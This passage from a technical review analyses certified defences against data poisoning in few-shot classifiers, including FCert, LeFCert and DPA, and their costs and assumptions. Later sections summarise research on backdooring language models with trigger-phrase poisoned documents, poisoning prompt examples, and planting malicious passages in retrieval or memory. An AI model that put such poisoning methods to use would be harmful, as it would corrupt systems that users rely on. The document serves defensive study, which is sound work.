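With 500 queries, the interval for the 61% would be 57% to 65%, but only for those five classes and 50 support pictures. Another draw might contain classes that are easier to tell apart, so more queries don't necessarily make the 61% a better estimate of accuracy across draws. The default protocol covers ten draws but gives only a very rough estimate for each.

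The graph results also depend on the protocol. On Cora, LeFCert's lead over FCert in clean accuracy was eight points in the default protocol and one point in the collective one. At T = 3, the lead was 14 points in the default protocol and six in the collective one. The default graph scores must come from more than 50 queries, since 50 queries can't produce a score of 79%, but Lai and colleagues don't give the number.

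Few-shot researchers normally run far more episodes. According to Lafargue and colleagues, 600 is the most common number, and one large comparison used 2,000. With 15 queries per class, 600 five-way episodes produce 45,000 answers. At the speed Lai and colleagues report, LeFCert would take about two minutes to run 600 default episodes on CIFAR-FS, so computing time was hardly an obstacle.

Running more episodes improves the estimate only up to a point, because the episodes reuse the same images. The bird test set has 1,770 images, so 600 tasks of 100 images each use every image about 34 times on average. The usual interval for CLIP on birds was ±0.28 points, but it was ±1.88 when Lafargue and colleagues used each image only once. The narrower interval accounts only for variation between tasks drawn from the same images, while the wider one also accounts for variation from new images.

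They recommend comparing methods on identical episodes and measuring the difference between them in each one, since an episode that is hard for one method is usually hard for the others. In their tests, this gave a clear result in 94 of 135 comparisons, while separate intervals for each method did so in 57. Publishing results for each episode would allow the same analysis of FCert and LeFCert. Wang and colleagues have released code for the CLIP image tests, so other researchers can run more episodes for FCert.

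### Relative and absolute gains

Lai and colleagues state LeFCert's improvements as percentages of the older method's score, which can make them hard to compare. At T = 3 on CiteSeer, LeFCert beats kNN by 444%, raising the score by 40 points, from 9% to 49%. On CIFAR-FS it beats kNN by only 100%, but the score rises by 48 points, from 48% to 96%. The 444% is so high mainly because kNN scored lower on CiteSeer than a classifier that always gives the same answer would.

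Relative figures can also understate an improvement. LeFCert's certified accuracy on CIFAR-FS is 24 points higher than FCert's, a relative gain of 33%. But the share of queries without a correct and certified answer falls from 28% to 4%, which may matter more to a user who worries about failures.

### Newer work

Among methods that learn from the support set, LeFCert still appears to have the best published certified accuracy on these image datasets against attacks that replace whole examples, up to its limit of T = 4. A classifier that uses only the class names probably does as well on CIFAR-FS. No independent team seems to have repeated either paper's tests.

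Recent research has mostly addressed other problems. Mohgaonkar and colleagues improved the certificates of partitioned classifiers, but for flipped labels and much larger training sets. *Rank-guided Diffusion for Noise Few-Shot Learning* (2026) addresses few-shot tasks whose support sets contain bad examples from the web or from non-expert labellers. Its method, CRDProto, searches for anomalies in the support vectors and repairs them with a diffusion model instead of discarding them. It is designed to improve accuracy with noisy examples, not to prove that no attack can change an answer.

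### Classes the encoder already knows

Although the test classes are new to the few-shot classifier, the encoder was probably trained on pictures of them. Separating training and test classes made sense when researchers trained their own encoders on the training classes, but CLIP's training pictures came from the internet and surely included many birds and most everyday objects.

Kravets and colleagues erased the test classes from CLIP and found that few-shot methods then did much worse. They argue that such benchmarks suit tasks whose classes the encoder has already learned, such as sorting familiar styles of clothing. The benchmarks don't show how well a method learns a class from the support examples alone.

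Kravets and colleagues didn't test FCert or LeFCert, but both would probably do worse on unfamiliar classes too. An encoder tends to put pictures of a familiar class close together, which improves clean accuracy and makes certificates larger. With an unfamiliar class, the distances would be more spread out and each altered example could do more damage, so certified accuracy might fall faster than clean accuracy. The citation networks may illustrate this. Their classes are probably harder for the encoder to separate, and every method's certification gap at T = 3 is larger there than on any of the image datasets. The proofs would still be valid, because they hold for any encoder, but they would cover fewer correct answers.

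## What certification costs in time and labelled examples

FCert and basic LeFCert need very little computation to certify an answer once the encoder has turned the pictures into vectors. The variants that add noise need far more, up to about an hour for five queries. For most users of FCert, though, the main burden is probably collecting labelled data, because each additional alteration it is meant to tolerate requires two more examples in each class.

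### Encoding takes most of the time

The smallest transformer version of CLIP cuts a picture into 49 patches and passes them and a summary token through about 85 million weights. This takes roughly 8.5 billion additions and multiplications per picture.

FCert's own computation is tiny by comparison. In a 5-way 10-shot task, it computes 50 distances between vectors of 512 numbers, which takes fewer than 100,000 operations. It then sorts five lists of ten distances and adds up a few of the distances. To test T = 4 against the group attack, it compares 20 pairs of bounds. LeFCert adds a second list of distances for each class and encodes five short sentences containing the class names. The user can store the vectors of the support pictures and the names, so each later query requires only one new pass through the image encoder.

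Wang and colleagues timed six methods on bird photographs. The times are in milliseconds per query, first for building the classifier from the support set and then for labelling the query.

| Method | Building, CLIP | Testing, CLIP | Building, DINOv2 | Testing, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 8.66 | 0.34 | 7.47 | 0.32 |
| Linear probing | 112.30 | 0.52 | 99.39 | 0.49 |
| kNN | 8.89 | 0.39 | 7.29 | 0.41 |
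| DPA | 10.13 | 0.41 | 8.07 | 0.34 |
| Bagging | 283.52 | 13.92 | 264.35 | 9.69 |
| FCert | 7.63 | 0.36 | 6.82 | 0.31 |

FCert was slightly faster than ProtoNet, but the difference is probably measurement noise, because both have to encode the same pictures. If the test used 25 support pictures, the default in that paper, FCert with CLIP took 0.31 ms for each of them, about as long as for the query. The two times should be similar if encoding takes up nearly all of the time.

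Linear probing takes about 100 ms longer because it has to fit a classifier. Bagging builds 1,000 small classifiers and collects a vote from each, so it takes about 37 times as long as FCert overall. Wang and colleagues don't name their hardware or state whether the testing time includes computing the certificate, but the certificate needs so few operations that including it would change the time little.

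Lai and colleagues used a single NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card and an Intel Xeon Platinum 8369B processor. Their times, in seconds, are for ten 5-way 10-shot episodes with five queries each.

| Dataset | FCert | LeFCert | kNN | DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 1.88 | 2.13 | 2.04 | 3.30 |
| tieredImageNet | 5.33 | 5.48 | 5.24 | 7.40 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.40 | 4.14 | 3.36 | 5.43 |
| Cora | 8.11 | 8.67 | 6.96 | 8.63 |
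| CiteSeer | 3.88 | 4.19 | 3.44 | 4.98 |

Using the class names made LeFCert 3% to 22% slower than FCert on the three image datasets. FCert computes the same number of distances on each dataset, but it took almost three times as long on tieredImageNet as on CIFAR-FS. The extra time must come from processing tieredImageNet's much larger images, not from computing the certificate.

These times work out to 43 ms per query for LeFCert on CIFAR-FS. Most of that time is spent on support images, since each episode has 50 of them and only five queries, so reusing one support set for many queries takes less time per query. In the collective protocol, which has one support set and 100 queries per class, LeFCert took 2.42 seconds on CIFAR-FS, or about 5 ms per query. If the test had only 100 queries in total, as the caption states, it took 24 ms per query.

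### A thousand noisy copies of every picture

LeFCert-L and LeFCert-LD average the encoder's output over 1,000 noisy copies of each picture. An episode with 50 support pictures and five queries therefore takes 55,000 encoder passes instead of 55. LeFCert-LD also runs each copy through a diffusion model to remove the noise.

On tieredImageNet, Lai and colleagues report 51.30 seconds for LeFCert-L and 3,678.23 seconds for LeFCert-LD. The table caption gives these as times for ten episodes, but the text gives them as times per episode. The number of noisy copies processed per second shows which is more likely.

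| Method and dataset | Copies per second if the time covers ten episodes | Copies per second if it covers one |
|---|---|---|
| LeFCert-L, CIFAR-FS (18.71 s) | 29,400 | 2,940 |
| LeFCert-L, tieredImageNet (51.30 s) | 10,700 | 1,070 |
| LeFCert-LD, tieredImageNet (3,678.23 s) | 150 | 15 |

At 8.5 billion operations per copy, 29,400 copies per second would require about 250 trillion operations per second. The card's peak is roughly 140 trillion at the reduced precision that CLIP normally uses, and real programs rarely come near it. So the times for the noisy variants are almost certainly per episode, unless the experiments used fewer copies than the paper states.

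For basic LeFCert, however, the caption seems to be right. Lai and colleagues write that it certifies the five queries of an episode within 0.9 seconds on every dataset. Its slowest time in the table is 8.67 seconds, which fits that claim only if it covers ten episodes. The table therefore probably mixes two units.

On this reading, an episode on tieredImageNet takes about half a second with LeFCert, 51 seconds with LeFCert-L and just over an hour with LeFCert-LD. If all the times instead cover ten episodes, each episode takes about five seconds with LeFCert-L and six minutes with LeFCert-LD. Running the 600 episodes usual in few-shot research would take LeFCert-LD about 25 days on the first reading, which is likelier, and two and a half days on the second. For LeFCert-LD, computing time may well explain why the published test is so small.

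Nearly all of LeFCert-LD's time on tieredImageNet is spent on the diffusion model, which works on 256 by 256 pixel images. On CIFAR-FS, where the model works on 32 by 32 images, an episode took only 42.51 seconds. That figure doesn't seem to include training the diffusion model, which Lai and colleagues had to do themselves for CIFAR-FS.

A user could again smooth the support images once and keep the vectors. If the published times are per episode, a new query on tieredImageNet would then take about one second with LeFCert-L and 67 seconds with LeFCert-LD.

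But 1,000 copies are too few for a proof with a small stated risk of error. The earlier calculation showed that 100,000 copies per picture would reduce the sampling error to a usable size. That would take 100 times as long, almost an hour and a half per episode for LeFCert-L and more than four days for LeFCert-LD. The published times are therefore for estimating certified accuracy, and valid certificates would take much longer unless someone finds a more efficient calculation.

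### Long lists of possible attacks

LeFCert-L also needs more computation as the number of examples grows, because it tries every choice of altered examples within a class. With ten examples there are at most 252 choices for any one number of alterations, but with 20 examples there are 167,960 ways to choose nine. A certificate at T = 9 also has to cover every smaller number of alterations in the class, which brings the total to about 432,000 choices per class. For each choice, LeFCert-L sorts two lists and computes a score, and it has to repeat most of this for every query. Lai and colleagues call the amount of computation reasonable for small K and T, which is true of their ten-shot tests.

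Most of this work looks avoidable. Let $d_1 \le \dots \le d_K$ be the sorted distances of a class, and suppose that altering an example can change its distance by at most $Lr$. After $t$ alterations, the $j$-th smallest distance $d'_j$ satisfies

$$d'_j \le \min(d_{j+t},\; d_j + Lr),$$

where $d_{j+t}$ counts as infinite if $j+t$ is greater than K. The first limit is the one FCert uses for arbitrary replacements. The second holds because no distance rises by more than $Lr$. In the ten-distance task with $Lr$ = 0.08, the true class's median of 0.30 can rise to at most 0.35 after one alteration and 0.38 after two.

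Adding up these limits over the distances left after trimming gives a valid bound without trying any combinations. The bound is exact for a single list when only the median is left. LeFCert-L has two lists, and bounding them separately allows for an attacker altering different examples in each, so the result could be somewhat looser than the full search. A user could compute this bound first and run the full search only for queries that it fails to certify.

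LeFCert-C, which certifies many queries together, goes through every way of dividing the budget among the classes, including divisions that leave part of it unused. The number of these is

$$\binom{T+C}{C}.$$

The number of cases is only 126 for T = 4 and five classes, but about 10 million for T = 9 and 20 classes. LeFCert-C has to check every query under each case, so the larger setting would require about 20 billion checks with 100 queries per class.

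LeFCert-C ran quickly in the published five-class tests, taking between 5.10 and 6.38 seconds on the four datasets, compared with 2.42 to 3.73 seconds for LeFCert. With 20 examples per class, which allow larger budgets, it still took less than 25 seconds. Lai and colleagues argue that the method is practical because few-shot tasks keep the budget small. This is reasonable for five classes, but the list also grows quickly with the number of classes, and a few-shot task can easily have 20 or 50.

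There is a shortcut here too. Whether LeFCert-C counts a query as lost depends only on how many alterations the division puts into that query's predicted class, because the method assumes that every rival class gets all the remaining alterations. A program can therefore tabulate the lost queries for each class and each number of alterations. It can then add the classes one at a time, keeping only the highest total losses for each number of alterations used so far. For T = 9 and 20 classes, this takes about 1,100 additions and comparisons instead of a search through 10 million divisions, and gives the same answer. The shortcut would not work for the tighter version suggested earlier, which limits every rival to its own share of the budget, so a user with many classes might have to choose between a fast certificate and a stronger one.

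### How many labelled examples a certificate takes

With K labelled examples per class, FCert can tolerate at most (K−1)/2 alterations, so tolerating T alterations requires at least 2T + 1 examples per class. Under the individual attack, the same minimum applies to any method that learns what the labels mean from the support set alone and treats all labels alike.

Under the group attack, T + 1 examples per class can be enough in ideal conditions, as they were for the fixed-radius classifier. The published methods need more. FCert and kNN need 2T + 1, as does DPA if the user assigns examples to parts by number. If DPA assigns them by a hash of each example's content, it needs 4T + 1, because replacing an example can affect two parts.

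| Altered examples to tolerate (T) | FCert, per class | FCert, 5 classes in total | FCert, 20 classes in total | DPA with hashed parts, per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15 | 60 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 45 | 180 | 17 |
| 7 | 15 | 75 | 300 | 29 |
| 10 | 21 | 105 | 420 | 41 |

These are the minimum numbers of examples for a certificate to be possible, and they are too few to certify most answers. With ten examples per class in the collective protocol on CIFAR-FS, FCert certified correct answers for 80% of queries at T = 1 and 72% at T = 2, but only 37% at its limit of T = 4. A user who wants most answers certified at a given T should probably collect well over the minimum.

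Collecting labelled examples is likely to take more time than computing. Suppose a user with 20 classes raises the limit from T = 2 to T = 4 by going from five examples per class to nine. Encoding the 80 extra pictures adds about 25 ms, at 0.31 ms each. If finding and checking a picture takes one minute, the user spends 80 minutes on them, and a specialist who labels medical scans may need much longer.

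Collecting more examples also doesn't help if the number of poisoned ones grows in step. Suppose an attacker controls a share $f$ of the whole support set and can choose which classes to target. The number of altered examples is then $f$ times C times K, while FCert can certify at most (K−1)/2 under the group attack. The certificate can cover the attack only if

$$f \le \frac{K-1}{2\,C\,K} < \frac{1}{2C}.$$

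FCert can tolerate poisoning of less than 10% of all labelled examples when there are five classes, and less than 1% when there are 50, however many examples the user collects. More examples help against an attacker who can plant only a fixed number of pictures. They also help if the user can limit the attacker's share of each class, because FCert can then tolerate poisoning of up to just under half of each class.

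With its usual trimming, LeFCert needs roughly as many examples as FCert to reach the same T. LeFCert-L can reach a larger T with the same number of examples, but only against tiny changes, and it needs many more encoder passes. A zero-shot classifier needs no examples if the class names are informative.

### Certificates for models trained from scratch

Certification takes far more time and labelled examples when the model learns its features from data that an attacker may have poisoned. Altering one example then affects the whole of training, and a defence has to limit or track that effect.

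DPA limits the influence of poisoned examples by training many separate networks, up to 1,000 on CIFAR-10 in the tests described earlier. Each network trains on only its own part of the images, so one pass over the data takes about as much computing for all of them together as for a single network trained on every image. But the user has to store all the networks and run every query through each of them.

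This saving disappears on graphs. To defend against attacks on labels, Gosch and colleagues divide only the labels among the parts, so every network still processes the whole graph. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the number of parts. On Cora-ML, training took 6.4 seconds per part, or about eight and a half minutes for 80 parts, on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, an older graphics card. A little over a third of that time was spent training with the original labels, and the rest generating extra labels and training with them. A single network without a defence would take about 2.3 seconds.

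Protecting the links between papers takes more parts. Gosch and colleagues used 800 on Cora-ML, which takes about 25 minutes at 1.9 seconds each. Each part took 1.9 seconds when artificial links doubled the number of links, but some of their experiments added up to 20 times the original number, which takes longer. On a network of 169,343 papers, a part took 67.8 seconds even when the number of links was only doubled. They note that the parts can train in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

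Finite Aggregation, which Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed in 2022, gets stronger certificates than DPA by training more models on overlapping data. It divides the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models. If each piece goes to 16 models, a defence with 50 models grows to 800, each trained on as much data as before, so training takes 16 times as much computation. Run-Off Election, a 2023 method by Rezaei and colleagues, improves the vote instead. The models first vote on all classes and then choose between the top two. This uses more of what each model has learned and needs no extra training.

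Another approach is to train only one model and track how poisoning could change it. *Abstract Gradient Training* calculates an upper and a lower limit for every weight at each training step, which together cover every permitted alteration of the data. This takes about four times as much computation as normal training, far less than training hundreds of models. However, the limits move further apart as training goes on. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, they can become too wide to prove anything after a few steps, especially with more than two classes. When they compared this method with their own on CIFAR-10, they used it to train only one linear layer on ready-made image features, for two passes over the data, and its guarantees were still much weaker than those of their own method.

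Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute exact certificates against flipped labels for very wide neural networks. An earlier exact method had to solve an optimisation problem that becomes intractable beyond a few hundred training examples. They found that with strong enough regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, every example gets the same weight in training whatever its label. With two classes, the prediction then depends on the sign of a sum in which each training label counts in proportion to its image's similarity to the query. The best attack is to flip labels in order of their contribution to the prediction, largest first, until the sum changes sign. Finding the certificate therefore takes little more than sorting and adding the contributions, much as in FCert.

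Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about five seconds on average with 50 parts and almost two minutes with 500. For handwritten digits, the average ranged from eight seconds to about four minutes. The time rises partly because the work of combining the results grows with the square of the number of parts. At five seconds per image, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 14 hours if the batches ran one after another.

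The strong regularisation may also lower clean accuracy. Gosch and colleagues list this as a drawback of the method, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the accuracy as competitive. Lukas Gosch co-wrote both papers, so they probably differ only in emphasis.

One variant of the method is harder to scale because it uses a different training loss and needs the similarity between every pair of training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which means 2.5 billion similarities, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested the variant without partitioning only on a smaller dataset of images of two digits.

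### Why frozen encoders avoid most of this

A frozen encoder doesn't learn from the support set, so altering one picture changes only that picture's vector. FCert can therefore find the worst possible effect by sorting distances. Voting defences also need less computation, since each voter can be a simple classifier on top of shared vectors. Wang and colleagues built 1,000 such classifiers for bagging in less than 0.3 seconds.

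A frozen encoder also reduces the number of labels needed for a certificate. To withstand 24 single changes to the training data, DPA needs at least 49 parts. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with 50 parts, each network trained on about 1,000 images, so 49 parts would use about 49,000 labelled images. With a frozen encoder, each part could contain just one example of each of the ten classes, for a total of 490. Good accuracy might well require more than one example per class in each part, but probably far fewer than 100.

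The certificates need this little time and labelled data partly because they assume that nobody has tampered with the encoder. The proof doesn't cover the data used to train it. Protecting CLIP's training with DPA would mean dividing its 400 million captioned pictures among many encoders. With 1,000 encoders, each would learn from only 400,000 pictures, and every query would have to pass through all of them.

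## What a certificate guarantees in a deployed system

A user may have to compute certificates from a support set that an attacker has already altered. Such a certificate is still useful, but its guarantee differs slightly from that of a certificate computed on a clean set and holds only under several assumptions.

### Starting from a set that may be poisoned

Suppose an attacker has replaced two of the birdwatcher's photographs, turning the clean support set $D$ into $D_p$. Undoing those two replacements would turn $D_p$ back into $D$, so each set is two replacements away from the other. In general,

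$$D_p \in \mathcal{B}(D,T) \iff D \in \mathcal{B}(D_p,T).$$

The birdwatcher can compute a certificate from $D_p$ without seeing $D$ or knowing which photographs are bad. A certificate of size T covers every set within T replacements of $D_p$. If the attacker altered at most T examples, the clean set $D$ is one of those sets, so it would give the same prediction. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, likewise note that the proofs behind partitioned voting defences don't assume clean training data.

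A certificate guarantees that the classifier's prediction matches the one it would make from the clean set, though that prediction may be wrong. The guarantee holds only if the certificate covers the changes needed to undo the attack. If an attacker can only add examples, the certificate must cover deletions, because deleting the added examples recovers the clean set.

An attacker who can't change an answer may still shrink its certificate. Suppose the clean certificate has size $m$ and the attacker alters $t \le m$ examples. Any set within $m-t$ replacements of $D_p$ is within $m$ replacements of $D$, so the certificate computed from $D_p$ has size at least $m-t$. For example, a certificate of size 4 on clean data is only guaranteed to have size at least 2 after two alterations. This bound also holds for the sizes FCert computes, because $t$ alterations shift its sorted distances by at most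 $t$ places. It can fail for LeFCert-L, because altering the same picture twice may move it twice the permitted distance from the original.

In the ten-distance task, FCert certified the prediction at T = 2 under the group attack. If an attacker moves the true class's example at 0.20 to a distance of 2, that class's median rises only to 0.35 and the prediction stays the same. But two further alterations could raise the median to 2, so the certificate drops to T = 1. If the attacker also moves the example at 0.25, the median rises to 0.60, which is still below the rival's 0.75, so the prediction remains correct but no longer has a certificate.

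An attacker who changes an answer with $t$ alterations can't give the new answer a certificate larger than $t-1$, because undoing those alterations takes at most $t$ replacements and restores the original answer.

### Acting only on large certificates

A user can pick a threshold, act only on predictions whose certificates are at least that large, and treat the other queries as unanswered. If the attacker altered no more examples than the threshold, every prediction the user acts on is the one the classifier would have made with the clean set.

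The rule reduces coverage, the share of queries that get an answer. The table applies the rule to the ten invented bird queries from earlier. The last column counts the answers that must remain above the threshold if the attacker alters as many photographs as the threshold allows. These are the queries whose clean certificates are at least twice the threshold.

| Threshold | Answered with a clean set | Correct among these | Certain to stay answered under attack |
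|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If the threshold for answering is set at T, the certified accuracy at 2T is the share of queries guaranteed to stay both correct and answered after T alterations. With FCert, this guarantee requires at least 4T + 1 examples per class instead of 2T + 1, or nine instead of five for two alterations.

In Lai and colleagues' collective protocol on CIFAR-FS, FCert with a threshold of 2 would answer 72% of queries correctly with a clean set, but would be guaranteed to answer only 37% correctly after two alterations. LeFCert's figures are 99% and 90% on CIFAR-FS, and 51% and 15% on CiteSeer. Coverage can be higher than certified accuracy because it also includes wrong answers that have certificates. FCert's clean accuracy on CIFAR-FS was 85%, so its coverage at a threshold of 2 is between 72% and 87%.

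A user can also send the unanswered queries to a zero-shot classifier. If the attacker stays within the threshold, every answer matches that of either the clean few-shot classifier or the zero-shot classifier, which relies only on the class names. The attacker may influence which of the two answers the user gets, but can't cause an error on a query that both classifiers would label correctly.

### Can the user trust the encoder?

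FCert's proof holds for any fixed encoder, including a poisoned one, so a valid certificate can accompany a wrong label. For example, if someone has poisoned the encoder so that it maps an image of a certain gull close to images of robins, FCert may label that gull "robin" with a large certificate.

Wang and colleagues assume that the encoder can be trusted. They argue that known targeted attacks on pretraining data change the vectors of only a few chosen inputs, while known untargeted attacks require poisoning the entire pretraining set. This is somewhat reassuring for a user who cares about average accuracy, but not for one whose query is among the targeted inputs.

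A trustworthy provider may also have collected poisoned data without noticing. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although they trained on over 20 times as much clean data. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

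Souly and colleagues tested only language models, so it is far from certain that their finding applies to image encoders. If it does, the size of CLIP's training set offers little protection against poisoning. Their backdoor needs a trigger in the input, so it wouldn't affect an ordinary query. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor, but a user who downloads a frozen encoder doesn't train it further. Their main finding undermines the argument that a huge dataset dilutes a little poison, but it doesn't show that anyone has poisoned CLIP or DINOv2.

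### The query, the class sizes and the budget

FCert's certificate applies to the query as the classifier receives it. If an attacker alters a picture of a wren so that its vector falls among those of robins, the classifier answers "robin", perhaps with the largest possible certificate. Wang and colleagues leave such attacks to future work and suggest combining FCert with a certified defence for the query.

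For example, with noise of 1 in the smoothed encoder described earlier, changing the query by at most 0.1 changes its distance to any support vector by at most 0.08. The attacker can raise the predicted class's trimmed average by up to 0.08 and lower a rival's by the same amount, so the two bounds must differ by more than 0.16. If the ten distances came from exact averages of such an encoder, FCert's bounds at T = 1 under the individual attack would be 0.35 and 0.70, and the gap of 0.35 would be large enough. Under the group attack at T = 2, the closest pair would be 0.60 and 0.75, and the gap of 0.15 would be slightly too small.

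The assumption that each class has a fixed number of examples is easier to justify. If the birdwatcher uses exactly ten pictures of robins from a website, each poisoned picture among them replaces a clean one, no matter how many the attacker uploads. FCert covers such replacements. A system that automatically accepts every submitted example doesn't meet this assumption.

The hardest thing to know is how many examples the attacker altered. Suppose the birdwatcher picks ten pictures of each of five species at random from a large website, and an attacker supplied 2% of the pictures of each species. The chance that at most four of the 50 are poisoned is 99.7%. If the attacker supplied 10%, the chance is 43%. A certificate against the individual attack suits this case better, because even at 10% there is a 99.2% chance that no species has more than four poisoned pictures, but fewer predictions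 will have that certificate. If the birdwatcher takes the top search results instead of a random sample, an attacker who can influence the ranking may supply far more than 10%.

The count can also grow over time. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, point out that most certificates assume an attacker who poisons a dataset once, before training. A system that learns from a stream of user feedback lets the attacker watch how the model changes and adjust the attack. The paper develops bounds for this case and works them out for estimating an average and for linear classifiers.

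FCert is less exposed to this problem than a model that updates its weights after each example. If the user rebuilds the classifier from the current support set, the certificate covers every way of altering T of those examples, however much the attacker learned beforehand. But if each new example has some chance of being poisoned and the user never replaces old ones, the number of poisoned examples will eventually exceed any fixed T.

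### How realistic is the threat?

The reviewers who accepted Wang and colleagues' FCert paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy doubted that poisoning of few-shot classifiers was widespread or realistic in broad settings. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker may be unable to poison a small support set from a trusted source. They justify the defence by pointing to users who download examples from the internet. Lai and colleagues also stress data from open, possibly untrustworthy sources.

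The value of a certificate against poisoning depends largely on where the examples come from. A birdwatcher who took all 25 photographs and kept them on their own computer gains little from one, while someone who collects pictures from strangers has more reason to want it. But other precautions are also easy when the task is this small. Retaking 25 photographs may be easier than collecting enough downloaded ones for a strong certificate. This is less true of rare diseases or new kinds of harmful content, where the user may depend on other people's examples.

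Certificates can also be useful without an attacker. If the birdwatcher mislabelled one photograph, the support set is one replacement away from a correct one, so any prediction with a certificate of at least 1 would have been the same without the mistake. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that FCert may help when some support examples are unusual for their class. Honest mistakes are probably more common than attacks in many few-shot tasks, so protection against them may be the stronger reason to use trimming.

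### Examples in a prompt

Many people now do few-shot learning by putting labelled examples in a language model's prompt (in-context learning), and attackers can poison these examples too. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack that lowered accuracy by up to 10% in tests on models including GPT-4. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that backdoors in such prompts work because the model learns both the real task and the hidden one from the same examples.

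FCert's proof doesn't apply to an ordinary prompt, because a language model processes all the examples together and one altered example can affect how it uses the rest. No published certificate appears to cover arbitrary changes to T examples in a single prompt.

Voting offers a way around this. A user could divide the examples among five separate prompts, restrict the model to a fixed list of labels and make its output repeatable. If all five answers agree, the gap is 5 votes. Under DPA's rule, that is enough to withstand two altered examples, provided each stays in its own prompt. The usual drawback remains, since each prompt has only a fifth of the examples.

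The nearest published guarantee for prompt examples is statistical. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, limit how much a prompt's context can lower accuracy below the model's zero-shot performance. Harmful examples tend to lower accuracy in the model's later layers, so the method takes an answer from an earlier layer once the model's confidence reaches a threshold. If no layer reaches it, the method uses the zero-shot answer. The threshold is chosen using a calibration set with both helpful and harmful contexts. Wynn and colleagues tested the method on eight in-context learning tasks and one question-answering task.

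If the user permits a loss of 5 percentage points, the guarantee keeps the average loss over many inputs within that limit, but it doesn't identify which answers are safe. It also depends on new inputs and contexts resembling those in the calibration set, which an attacker can prevent by inventing a new kind of poisoned example. The method therefore protects better against ordinary mistakes, such as a nurse labeling a non-urgent case as urgent, than against a determined attacker.

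### Retrieved passages

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has a similar problem. A search system finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt, but an attacker may have planted some of them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first certified defence, RobustRAG. It divides the passages into groups, gets a separate answer from each, and combines the answers using their keywords or the model's next-word probabilities.

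Xiang and colleagues mostly tested RobustRAG with one planted passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, it had a clean accuracy of 71% and a certified accuracy of 38%, a certification gap of 33 points. Ordinary RAG had a clean accuracy of 69% and no certificates, so the defence did not reduce clean accuracy in this test. As in few-shot classification, any method that relies only on the passages needs more useful honest passages than malicious ones.

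Voting is harder with free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. *SMSR* (2026), a study of AI agents with long-term memory, shows that an attacker can exploit this by repeating one malicious claim. If the honest answers are all worded differently, the malicious minority can win a vote over exact text. Voting on the verdict instead reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 37.8%. A few-shot classifier avoids this problem because its labels come from a fixed list.

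Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that RobustRAG loses information when it reduces answers to keywords or probabilities, and that this limits its accuracy when there is no attack. Their method generates an answer from each passage, uses a second model to detect contradictions, and keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If sets tie for largest, it favours passages that the search engine ranked higher. They prove that the method very probably excludes every malicious passage if at most a fifth are malicious, the number of passages is large, and the contradiction detector rarely errs.

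Meeting one of the last two conditions makes the other harder to meet. With eight honest passages, the theorem requires the detector to wrongly flag less than 6.25% of honest pairs as contradictory, and the permitted error rate shrinks as the number of passages grows. The detector that Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70.2% accurate on an adversarial one. It may therefore fail to meet the condition, but these results can't settle that because the tests also count other kinds of error. FCert doesn't need this assumption because it measures distances instead of using another model to detect contradictions.

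*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to FCert because it works with vectors. It forms many small combinations of the retrieved passages, turns each combination into a vector, and looks for the smallest ball that contains more than half of the vectors. The model then receives a weighted average of the passages in the combination at the centre. On the MSMARCO dataset, with 20% of the passages poisoned, accuracy was 71% and the attacks that Tan and colleagues tried succeeded 1% of the time.

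Those results are for particular attacks. The proof bounds how far the final vector can move, but doesn't show that the answer stays the same. FCert also compares its bounds across classes, but a model that writes free text has no simple boundary to compare a movement against.

Clean combinations must also form a majority. If an attacker planted two of ten passages, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, which is a majority, but only 56 of the 120 possible triples are. Larger combinations carry more information but tolerate less poison, as do larger random samples in bagging.

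### Generated text

Ghitu and Wicker extend DPA to text-generating models whose fine-tuning data an attacker can alter. They define two guarantees, *stability*, which means the attacker can't change the output at all, and *validity*, which means the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output. Their method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, computes how many alterations the attacker would need to force that harmful output.

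Suppose 20 models vote on the next word of some cleaning advice. Nine choose "You", eight choose "To", and three choose other words. "You" leads by only one vote, so there is no guarantee that it still wins after even one alteration. But for an attacker to make "ammonia", which has no votes, win outright, at least seven models have to switch to it, since six switches can at best produce a tie. Guaranteeing that a harmful word doesn't win (validity) can therefore be much easier than guaranteeing that the winner stays the same (stability), and validity is often what the user cares about.

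In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a small language model. The combined system picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. For the median test case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. This figure doesn't measure certified accuracy, because a wrong tool call can have a large certificate too. Querying all 500 copies in turn made answers about 500 times slower.

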